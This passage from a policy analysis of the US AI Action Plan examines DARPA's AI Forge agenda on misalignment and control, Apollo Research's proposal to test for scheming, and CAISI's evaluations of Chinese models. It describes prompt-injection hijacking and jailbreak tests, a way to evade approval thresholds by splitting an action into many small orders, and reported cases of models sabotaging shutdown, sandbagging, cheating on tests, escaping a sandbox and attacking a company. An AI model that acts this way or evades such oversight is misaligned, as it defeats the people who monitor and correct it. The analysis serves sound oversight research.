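Steptoe argued that the plan kept the earlier concerns about AI safety but dropped the term. The firm noted that the phrase "AI safety" is absent, yet the plan covers interpretability, control, model evaluation, cyberattacks and weapons. It concluded that the administration was "indeed concerned by a range of AI safety issues". That is true of the range as a whole, but a government can worry about cyberattacks and weapons without worrying about losing control of AI. Of the topics Steptoe listed, only interpretability and control support its argument with respect to loss of control.

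Mowshowitz went further, writing that the plan was an attempt to prepare for artificial general intelligence and its risks as well as the drafters could manage "without explaining that it is doing this". Ball's own views fit this only in part. In September 2025, two months after the plan came out, he told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within twenty years was at least 80 percent, so he plainly did not leave superintelligence out of the plan because he thought it far-fetched. But he rated the risk of a model "going rogue" as low and said he did not really believe in that threat. He worried that the armed forces would adopt AI too slowly. Ball had to get the text past many agencies and three signatories, so his opinions do not settle what the administration meant, but they make it unlikely that he wrote the plan with an unstated fear of loss of control.

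The rival interpretation is that the White House wanted reliable systems because people will not use unreliable ones. This is much closer to the officials' stated reason, and some advocates of interpretability argued partly on the same grounds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* linked its case to the growing wish to use AI in military, intelligence and other high-stakes work. It recommended research funding, agreements between government laboratories and interpretability experts, and a preference for interpretable AI in federal purchasing.

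The White House did not, though, make reliability a condition of adoption. Officials proposed changing the purchasing rules only to exclude developers whose models show ideological bias, and proposed no similar rule for interpretability. They also recommended giving every federal employee who could benefit from a frontier language model access to one, and did not make that access depend on any breakthrough. They came closest to setting a condition for safety-critical and homeland-security uses, where they wrote that all AI should be secure, robust and resilient, but this was a recommendation and not a requirement.

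Whether the motive matters depends on how much the two kinds of research overlap. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball for the podcast, summarized Ball's view as being that many measures against catastrophic risks also make products more reliable. Mowshowitz largely agreed, writing, "You can't deploy what you can't rely upon." He thought anyone who wanted to win the race with China should spend far more on alignment, even if they saw no other catastrophic risk. He conceded that safety and rapid progress would conflict at some point, but thought current spending was far below that point.

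The buyer and the safety researcher have similar needs when a system makes unintentional mistakes. If the depot's agent misreads part numbers in two orders out of a hundred, both want to know why, and an interpretability tool that finds the cause helps both. Their needs differ when an agent behaves well whenever it detects a test. The buyer sees a low error rate over thousands of trial orders and signs the contract. The safety researcher cannot accept that rate as evidence that the agent is safe, because the trials may have shown only how it acts during a test. She needs tools that can find a concealed goal inside the model, or safeguards that hold even if the model has one. A program that aims only at reliability could succeed without building either.

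Some analysts who liked the research passage still thought something was missing from the plan. In Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called the plan a "missed opportunity" to discuss loss of control. Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien of IAPS objected to the emphasis on a race with China, arguing that it played down a danger both countries might share, "powerful AI systems operating outside of any human's control". They suggested that the two governments could agree to preserve features that make today's systems easier to control, such as reasoning that a model writes out in human language. A contributor to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025) credited the White House with recognizing part of the "black box" problem but complained that it had ignored how superintelligence would make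 the problem worse.

The plan gives interpretability a heading and three recommendations, so the American Enterprise Institute's article *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) was wrong to list "Interpretability and Model Behavior" first among the gaps the plan overlooked. The article also described these gaps as areas where the federal government may need to do more, which is easier to defend.

Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, welcomed the passage but warned that nobody knew how much funding it would get and that the commitment might turn out to be "little more than lip service". O'Brien wanted the DARPA program to take on security and reliability questions that companies neglect, such as what happens when many agents interact.

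## What became of the research commitments

DARPA has carried out the first of the AI Action Plan's three research actions, at least on paper. On June 1, 2026, a little over ten months after the White House published the plan, the agency announced AI Forge, a program on interpretability, control and robustness. The program's research agenda explicitly lists misalignment as a reason not to trust an AI agent. There is much less evidence of work on the other two actions, a new federal research strategy and a hackathon.

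### AI Forge and DARPA's other programs

Some DARPA programs on similar subjects predate the plan, so they cannot be a response to it. DARPA opened *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2024) to proposals in June 2024, under President Biden. In March 2025 DARPA (2025) briefed potential bidders on SABER, a program to build a red team (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) for AI used on the battlefield. The team would combine physical, cyber and electronic-warfare attacks, so SABER deals with what an enemy could do to a system.

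CLARA is newer, with proposals due in April 2026. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, its teams will combine predictive models with rule-based reasoning for uses such as medical decisions and supply chains. This work overlaps with the plan's subject, but AI Forge is the program that DARPA explicitly ties to the plan. *AI Forge* (2026), the agency's research agenda for universities, quotes the White House's recommendation as the source of its three research areas.

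The program took shape slowly. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for a hearing on January 14, 2026, repeated the recommendation but named no program that carried it out. That same month, DARPA brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen agencies from the intelligence community and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. They agreed on fifteen research challenges, five for each area, which DARPA plans to revise every six months.

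DARPA justifies the program by arguing that companies see little immediate profit in meeting the military's requirements for AI. Military systems must act faster than people can traditionally oversee, work with old equipment and meet strict certification rules. Matthew Marge, who manages the program, told a conference in August that "the market will not solve this organically" (Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*).

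### Misalignment in the research agenda

The White House had left "control" undefined. DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", and includes the means to correct a system quickly and to extend human oversight as systems become more capable. The House Science Committee had already glossed the plan's phrase as "ensuring AI systems remain in human control". Both readings are closer to the safety researchers' meaning than to the engineers'. DARPA also consulted the plan's authors, which makes its definition fairly good evidence of what they wanted. (The AI companies at the January workshop helped set the challenges too, so the wording may owe something to them.)

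Misalignment is most explicit in the challenge on sandboxes for agents. DARPA wants researchers to design the sandboxes on a "zero-trust" principle, assuming that the agent inside may not be trustworthy. Its reasons are "internal misalignment", where the goals an agent has learned diverge from what its operator intends, and unpredictable behavior that emerges during long tasks, neither of which involves an attacker. DARPA gives the hypothetical example of an AI system that goes rogue while running scientific research, and asks for limits that would stop it from doing physical or digital harm. It also wants sandboxes to keep an agent that works across classification levels from accidentally leaking secrets, which is close to the case of the agent that uploaded the client folder.

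Another challenge concerns two failures of intent that DARPA says arise in training. In goal misspecification, the training objective fails to capture what people want. DARPA describes the second, goal misgeneralization, as an ability that works in training but "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. Safety researchers normally use the term for nearly the opposite case, in which the system remains competent in the new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Such a system is harder to notice and stop than one that simply breaks down.

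DARPA's proposed remedy is a model that can detect its own uncertainty and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. This should help when a model is honestly confused, but it would do little about one that understood its instructions and hid that it was disregarding them.

DARPA raises concealment in the challenge on evaluation. It warns that capable agents can learn to recognize a test and "game" it, which makes their scores a poor guide to how they will behave in use. It asks for tests that change over time and include sudden disruptions, and for red teams that look for deception and "goal drift". It also wants ways to estimate the risk of rare catastrophic failures instead of average performance. These requests go beyond the reliability an ordinary buyer would look for, even though the agency presents the program as a way to speed up adoption.

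Military use limits how tightly the agents can be controlled. The sandboxes must contain an agent "without degrading mission effectiveness", and DARPA accepts that checking every action before it happens could be too slow. It suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions and auditing the others afterward. A misaligned agent at a supply depot could defeat such a scheme by placing hundreds of small orders, each below the threshold for approval. Another challenge covers ways to intervene while an agent is running, by changing its standing instructions, altering the model's internal signals, taking away its tools or pausing it. These interventions depend on the monitor noticing the problem in time.

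The interpretability challenges are also relevant, though less directly. DARPA wants tools that can trace an agent's unexpected behavior back to a particular part of its training, and it warns that automated explanations could be fluent but false. One of the five challenges, on checking the scientific results that AI systems produce, has little to do with control. The five robustness challenges deal with attacks, including backdoors and data poisoning. In one of them, DARPA says the benefits of letting systems keep learning in the field outweigh the risks, and the risks it discusses there come from adversaries who corrupt the data.

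These challenges mostly concern deviations and perhaps bounded loss of control, the lower degrees on Apollo Research's scale. DARPA addresses later systems only in general terms, when it speaks of laying the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The contributors who reposted Marge's launch letter on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, still welcomed the program as "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military use (*Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*).

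### The center's role and the money

The center helped to shape the agenda, but there is little sign that it controls the program. DARPA said in its launch statement, *AI Forge* (2026), that it had developed the program jointly with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and "in close collaboration" with the center, and NSF uses the same wording on its *AI Forge* page. In the agenda, DARPA credits all three with guidance on the challenges. Marge showed a diagram in which DARPA leads, and NSF co-leads, a governing council that approves projects. The diagram also included advisory boards for AI companies and national-security officials, but not the center.

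The research forum's site, run by a contractor, lists the center as one of thirteen government sponsors (GovSignals' *About AI Forge*). None of these accounts describes it as voting on projects or sharing the costs, which fits its supporting role in the plan.

Universities will do the research in "project ventures" of up to a year. In a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA estimated their cost at $750,000 to $3 million or higher and expected to make several awards a year. According to GovSignals, the first cycle capped a project's budget at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead but not computing. Five awards at that cap would come to $7.5 million. DARPA's request did not state a total for the program.

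Whether any of this money reaches work on misalignment depends on what universities propose. Each may submit one proposal per cycle, on one of the fifteen challenges, so a university that chooses the sandbox challenge must pass over the other fourteen. DARPA also asked universities to rank the three research areas by interest. Safety nonprofits cannot lead a project, because the forum accepts proposals only from American universities and military academies. A university may bring in outside partners with the approval of Riverside Research, which manages the forum, but national laboratories cannot take part at all.

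Universities are clearly interested. DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses to the request for information, but no awards. On August 26, 2026, GovSignals' site showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results, so the only evidence so far is the agenda. The lack of projects does not mean that the program has stalled, because it had launched less than three months earlier and a university has to submit a written proposal, give a pitch and negotiate a contract before work can start.

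### A strategy, a hackathon and meetings on evaluation

The second research action was a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, led by the White House science office. The plan would cover the next three to five years, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal research on computing. On April 29, 2025, the science office asked the public how to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 version. It closed the request a month later, almost two months before the Action Plan came out. Respondents therefore could not address the Action Plan's call for research on control, although some may have raised the subject on their own.

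In January 2026 the House Science Committee could cite only that request. Michael Kratsios, who runs the science office, was the witness at its hearing. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), he reduced the plan to three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Interpretability and control don't fit well under any of them. No published version of the strategy has turned up since.

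A September 2025 memo did part of the strategy's job. In it, Kratsios and the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agency heads which areas of research to favor. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the list for AI included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" along with robustness against attack. The memo is firmer than the Action Plan in one way, because it went to agency heads under the budget director's name. But the agencies still have to find the money, and the list also includes new AI architectures and high-performance systems.

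The third action was a hackathon, and no public record of it has been found. CLARA includes hackathons, but they are competitions among the program's own research teams, whereas the White House wanted an event for invited academics. The plan named no lead agency, so none was accountable for the hackathon, which may partly explain the lack of a record.

The White House had also asked the center to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers could share what they had learned about evaluating AI. No record of these meetings has turned up either, but they could have taken place without any announcement, unlike a hackathon, which needs publicity to attract participants. The January workshop for AI Forge brought similar people together, though its purpose was to choose research problems.

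The Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, tried to determine how much of the whole plan had been carried out. It found that, as of August 27, 2026, agencies had completed a public product for seven of the 103 recommendations, partly carried out 54 and were still working on nine. It could not verify the other 33 from public sources. It judged that progress was easiest to show where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. The missing strategy is therefore stronger evidence of an unmet commitment than the missing meetings, because a strategy is a document and is of little use to agencies and researchers until they can read it.

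### Reliability, governability and scheming

Research takes years, but the Pentagon is already buying AI systems and needs rules for deciding which ones to trust. In a separate part of the Action Plan, the White House asked the Pentagon, the intelligence director's office and NIST to refine their existing frameworks for responsible AI. It also wanted the intelligence community to publish a standard on AI assurance, meaning the evidence that a system will work as it should.

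On October 9, 2025, Apollo Research argued in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* that the existing frameworks already contain two principles that a misaligned model would violate. The first, reliability, requires that a model tend to behave as its developers or operators intend. The second, governability, requires that they be able to control it, prevent unintended consequences and disengage it if necessary.

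The argument concerns scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its real abilities or aims. A scheming model violates the reliability principle because it does something other than what its operators intend, however good its results look. If it also tries to disable its monitors or copy itself elsewhere, it violates the governability principle. Apollo Research notes that, in test environments, models have already deliberately underperformed, sabotaged shutdown mechanisms and tried to copy what they believed to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). An official who accepts the two principles therefore has a reason to test for scheming without adopting a new doctrine about AI safety.

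The memo sets out a procedure for this. Testers would check for eight kinds of behavior, including subverting oversight, deliberately answering questions wrongly, secretly gaining access to forbidden tools and gaming a score. They would run the tests first in controlled conditions and then in realistic ones, where the model would start with unclassified information and little authority. A model that showed any worrying behavior would return to the earlier stage. Agencies would decide beforehand what results they would accept. Until new guidance was ready, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security could write acceptable failure rates into prototype agreements, which are more flexible than ordinary purchasing contracts.

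Apollo Research acknowledges that a model may be scheming even if a test finds no sign of it, so it also recommends control evaluations, which check whether safeguards would limit the damage from undetected scheming. These evaluations would make it possible to measure whether a system meets the principle of governability, for example by testing whether an operator can still disconnect a model that resists.

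The argument is convincing as a reading of the principles but less so as a claim that current testing covers the problem. An agency can satisfy a general requirement of reliability without checking whether the model recognized that it was being tested. Apollo Research therefore needed officials to include scheming in the new guidance. The failure rates Apollo proposed have a similar weakness, because the measured rate may be too low if the model hides its behavior. Some of the eight behaviors are also hard to identify. A tester can easily record a wrong answer but has to infer that the model gave it on purpose.

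Like the memo, DARPA's agenda, published eight months later, calls for tests for deception and safeguards that assume an agent may be misaligned. DARPA credits the January workshop, the Action Plan and conversations with the people who wrote the plan as sources, so the resemblance suggests a shared concern more than Apollo Research's influence. Apollo Research wanted conditions that a model must meet before an agency deploys it, whereas DARPA is offering grants to universities that want to study the problem.

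The Wilson Center singles out national-security measures as the best public evidence of progress, but these have a different emphasis. Besides CAISI's evaluations, it cites two presidential memoranda. One told agencies to speed up access to advanced models, plan for high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies, and the other dealt with cloud security and managing cyber risks. As the Wilson Center describes them, these measures are meant to get AI into use and keep intruders out. Its discussion does not mention the intelligence community's standard on AI assurance.

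| Action in the plan | Responsible body | Public evidence of delivery | Does the work address misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with the center and NSF | AI Forge, with fifteen challenges and nearly 130 university responses; no active projects on August 26, 2026 | Yes, explicitly in the control challenges |
| National AI R&D Strategic Plan | White House science office | Request for comments in 2025; no published plan found | Unknown; the September 2025 memo on research priorities includes controllability |
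| Hackathon | Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, NSF and the center | No record found | Unknown; the plan's wording points mainly to security flaws and unauthorized use |
| Twice-yearly meetings on evaluation | The center | No record found | Unknown |
| Refined frameworks for responsible AI | Pentagon, intelligence director's office and NIST | Still in preparation in October 2025, according to Apollo Research | Only if the new guidance includes tests for scheming, as Apollo Research proposed |
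| Standard on AI assurance | Intelligence director's office, with the Pentagon and the center | Absent from the Wilson Center's discussion of progress | Unknown |

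## What the published evaluations of Chinese models measured

The AI Action Plan also told the center to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it published at least five evaluations, covering several DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The center measured how capable these models are and, in some cases, how easily people can abuse or trick them. It reported no test of whether the models misbehave when nobody is trying to make them.

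### DeepSeek, September 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, meaning it publishes their weights so anyone can download, run and alter them. On September 30, 2025, the center released its evaluation of three of them: R1, its update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring different models in the same way. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies.

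The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved "over 20% more tasks", a relative difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, V3.1 fixed 54.8 percent and Opus 4 fixed 66.7 percent, a difference of 12 percentage points, or 22 percent more bugs. The gap was much larger on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, where V3.1 solved 40 percent and GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, the two countries' best models scored almost the same.

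Besides ability, the center tested resistance to jailbreaking and repetition of misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of the narratives as the American ones, though the rates were low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for V3.1 of 5 percent of answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

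### A ratio of twelve

The result most relevant to agents concerned hijacking, in which an agent follows malicious instructions planted in its work. NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to be hijacked than agents running on American frontier models.

In a test of this kind, the testers play both the user and the attacker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes HijackEval, the center's private hijacking benchmark, and the 2025 test probably worked similarly. An agent in a simulated office has tools for handling invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers might ask it to summarize the morning's mail, after hiding a line in one message that tells it to forward the user's login code to an outside address. Then they let it work and check what it did.

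An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the planted task. In HijackEval, the center also checks for partial completion, so an agent can fail without finishing the task. In the DeepSeek evaluation, hijacked agents in a simulated environment sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), downloaded and ran malware, and sent out users' login credentials. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent fell for the attack.

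Press accounts give some of these rates. Ticong reported that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, about nine times the 4 percent rate for American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 percent of hijack attempts, while the leading American model produced none.

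The headline ratio of 12 is an average for a third model, R1-0528, and NIST's summary omits the two rates behind it. The ratio could come from 36 percent against 3, or from 12 percent against 1, a difference that would matter to a firm choosing a model. The American rate cannot have been much above 8 percent, since DeepSeek's would then have exceeded 100. The jailbreaking ratio is also about 12 to 1, but NIST published both of those rates, and they show that jailbreaks of DeepSeek's model worked almost every time.

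A large ratio can also make the better model look safer than it is. If an attacker can send unlimited emails and each has an independent 37 percent chance of working, five emails give him about a 90 percent chance of at least one hijacking. At 4 percent, he needs about 56 emails for the same chance, which he could still easily send. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that ignores a trick once will often ignore it again, so the number of emails needed could be much higher. The test shows a serious weakness in DeepSeek's models and a smaller one in the American models.

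### Kimi K2 Thinking and the eight-month lag

In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on eight benchmarks in hacking, software, science and mathematics. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Only some of the scores fit this description. Both models scored 40 percent on Cybench, but Kimi scored 50.5 percent to V3.1's 36.7 on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Kimi also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

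The center did not estimate Kimi's lag in months or report any hijacking or jailbreaking results, but it repeated the political test with more questions. Kimi agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English.

The center first estimated a model's lag in months after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks, and concluded that it trailed the frontier by about eight months.

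The center calculated that figure using item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The center estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. It then converted ability to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

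GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

To convert differences in score into months, the center plotted each model's ability against its release date and drew a trend line through each country's leading models. The American line is roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

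In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 Pro matches American models only two months old. DeepSeek and the center disagree largely because they chose different tests. V4 Pro looks nearly equal to its rivals in mathematics, where all the leading models score above 90 percent. But it scored far below GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles (46 percent against 79), and on PortBench, where models rewrite software tools in another programming language (44 against 78). The center's comparison is more credible because it committed to its benchmarks beforehand, and because PortBench is private, so a developer cannot have trained a model on its answers. However, outsiders cannot check a private test.

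A single ability score also hides differences between subjects. A model that is weak at hacking and strong at mathematics can get the same score as one with the opposite profile, though a criminal could do much more harm with the second.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In its July assessment, the center called it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. The center matched the model's overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its hacking ability to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These dates imply lags of about six months overall and four months in hacking, though the center did not state a lag in months.

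These figures do not show that China had closed part of the eight-month gap, because the center had dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, from the set of tests. GLM-5.2 also remained well behind the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to build attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it earned 21.4 percent of the available points, compared with 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

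The GLM-5.2 assessment includes the fullest published hijacking test in the series. The center gave agents four kinds of malicious task through emails, calendar events and documents. For each model, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks on one set of scenarios, as a competent attacker would, then measured that attack's success rate on a separate set. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

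NIST had found in earlier hijacking experiments that a model can resist old attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so the center also used an automated system that keeps devising attacks for the model being tested. GLM-5.2 withstood these attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task through one channel, so the center was right to say only that the model was "probably" more robust.

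GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were inconsistent. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks for no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. A determined user who runs the model on his own computers can remove its refusals.

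For the security and safeguard tests, the center ran the American models with the extra filters that their developers add for the public, and it ran the Chinese models without any. A firm hosting an open-weight model would probably run it without filters too, so the comparison is useful to a buyer. It is less useful for deciding whether Chinese developers train their models worse, since part of the difference may come from the filters.

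On July 23, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the center and UK AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The center had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent in its own assessment, so small differences between evaluations deserve little weight. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

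The two institutes also used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The attack has 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

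The institutes could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability therefore rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error. They did not convert the estimate to months. The center's chart of hacking ability since early 2025 shows both countries' trend lines rising, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted. UK AISI planned its own tests of Kimi K3 after the weights' release, on the same basis as its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

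| Model | Closest American comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | No figure in months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in agent tasks | No figure in months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Similar to GPT-5 | About eight months, as CAISI estimated |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 in hacking | About six and four months, going by release dates |
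| Kimi K3 (hacking only) | Above GLM-5.2, well below the leading US models | No figure in months |

### Which dangers the tests cover

The client files could leak through a disloyal employee, a hidden instruction, a planted trigger or the agent's own shortcut, and these measurements can be sorted the same way. Most concern misuse or plain ability.

| What the center measured | Models | Source of harm |
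|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, software and reasoning | All except Kimi K3 | None directly |
| Hacking ability | All | Mainly misuse |
| Jailbreaking and refusals | DeepSeek (2025), GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 in part | Misuse |
| Resistance to planted instructions | DeepSeek (2025), GLM-5.2 | Agent hijacking |
| Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking | None of the four; political bias |
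| Cost or adoption | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro | None |
| Hidden triggers | None | Backdoor |
| Deception, sabotage, awareness of being tested, resistance to shutdown | None | Misalignment |

Hacking ability is relevant to loss of control because an agent that breaks into networks without instructions needs the same skills as one that a criminal directs. A model that can complete a 32-step attack alone could do more damage if it escaped control than one that gets stuck at step 11. But the institutes told Kimi K3 to attack, so the result doesn't show whether it would do so unasked.

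The political bias lacks the concealment that makes a backdoor dangerous, because anyone can find it by asking about Chinese politics. It might still look like a backdoor, since it probably reflects choices by the developer or the Chinese government, and in Kimi's case it mostly appears when the user writes in Chinese.

The published evaluations include no backdoor test, which is surprising because Lutnick's list and the Action Plan both call for the center to assess foreign systems for backdoors. One likely reason is that backdoors are hard to find, since a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to search a vast number of possible inputs. The center might also have tested for them without publishing the results. The published evaluations therefore neither support nor rule out the claim that Chinese models contain backdoors.

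The lack of tests for misalignment is easier to explain, because the center's instructions on foreign models do not clearly ask for them. It also affects how far readers can trust the other results, since a model that recognized a test could hold back and score below its ability. The center reproduced some of the developers' published scores to rule out errors in its own set-up. That check would reveal a model that did worse for the center than for its developer, but not one that held back for both.

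Outsiders have since reported a kind of behavior that the center did not test for. Frontier Security, an American company, said that Kimi K3 had got out of a test environment built by UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Frontier Security's founder was still mainly concerned about misuse, since he concluded that the model would be good for hacking.

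The center came closest to studying misalignment in Chinese models in November 2025, when it used a language model to search its own test logs for agents that had cheated. This review was not part of the evaluation series. NIST reported that GPT-5 had solved three Cybench puzzles by finding the answers online and that OpenAI's o3 had done so once. OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five software tasks with code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. No DeepSeek model succeeded by any of these methods. However, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models tried to guess answers without solving the puzzles, as did every American model in that comparison, and DeepSeek's R1-0528 edited the tests on one or two software tasks.

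These numbers are small, and NIST warned that its search tool could miss cases. Unlike the security results, though, they favor the Chinese models. The American models cheated successfully more often, possibly because they were more capable, so a ranking by cheating would not have supported the message that American AI is the safe choice. It also would not have shown that Chinese models are better aligned, since a weaker model that tries to cheat and fails has the same fault as one that succeeds.

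### Competition with China

Lutnick used the first evaluation to promote American products, saying that it proved "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The choice of measurements suited that purpose, because download counts, prices and Communist Party narratives show a lot about who is winning customers and influence but nothing about whether a model can escape control. American models appear in all five evaluations only as the standard of comparison.

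In Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the charge is that NIST turned open science into a security scare.

Eric Hartford, who builds open models, points out that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by DeepSeek. He is right that the center did not show bad intent, but the absence of evidence means little because the center reported no search for a backdoor. The hijacking result also doesn't depend on intent, since an agent that gives login codes to a stranger endangers its user even if its developer is honest.

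The later evaluations are harder to dismiss as advertising for American companies because they include results that reflect well on Chinese models. In 2025 the center found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that public attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2, and it published Kimi K3's one complete break-in alongside the American models' better record.

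The series may still mislead readers by ranking Chinese models against American ones, which suggests that the main choice is between countries. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) opens by complaining that Washington and Beijing had spent a week arguing about whose models to use, when the more important news was the attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model for its defense after an American one proved too heavily restricted to help. A model's compliance with hacking requests counts against it in a safeguards test, but here it was useful to the defenders.

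National comparisons are somewhat useful to anyone worried about loss of control, mainly because they estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. If the White House was right that risks in American models soon appear in foreign ones, the center's estimate suggests that "soon" means well under a year. The Chinese developer may then publish the weights, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But models with similar abilities may have different tendencies, because those depend on how each company trains its models. Only a direct test would show whether a Chinese model shares an American model's tendencies.

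Hijacking results cannot replace such a test. An agent resists hijacking by ignoring a stranger's instructions and carrying on with its task. An agent with a goal of its own might do this very well, since the stranger's request would get in its way, while a gullible model may have no hidden aims at all. GLM-5.2's perfect record against public attacks is therefore reassuring for a firm worried about malicious emails, but it does not show what the agent would do if a rule prevented it from finishing a job.

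The center already has most of what it would need to test whether agents break limits without being hijacked. It could run HijackEval's simulated office without a planted message, give the agent a task that it can finish only by breaking a stated limit, and count how often it breaks the limit and whether it admits this afterward. It could run the same test on American and Chinese models. The results would be harder to interpret than a hijacking rate, because an agent may break a rule through confusion, but they would address the one cause of the leaked files that the published evaluations leave out.

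## The center's work on the security of AI agents

The center was studying agent hijacking before it dropped the word "safety" from its name. Its staff published their first experiments in a post on January 17, 2025, three days before President Trump took office, and updated it that December under the new name. The work continued under the new administration because an agent that a stranger can turn against its user is a security flaw by any definition. By early 2026 the center was also writing about agents that misbehave without an attacker, which is the part of its published work closest to loss of control.

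### The experiments of January 2025

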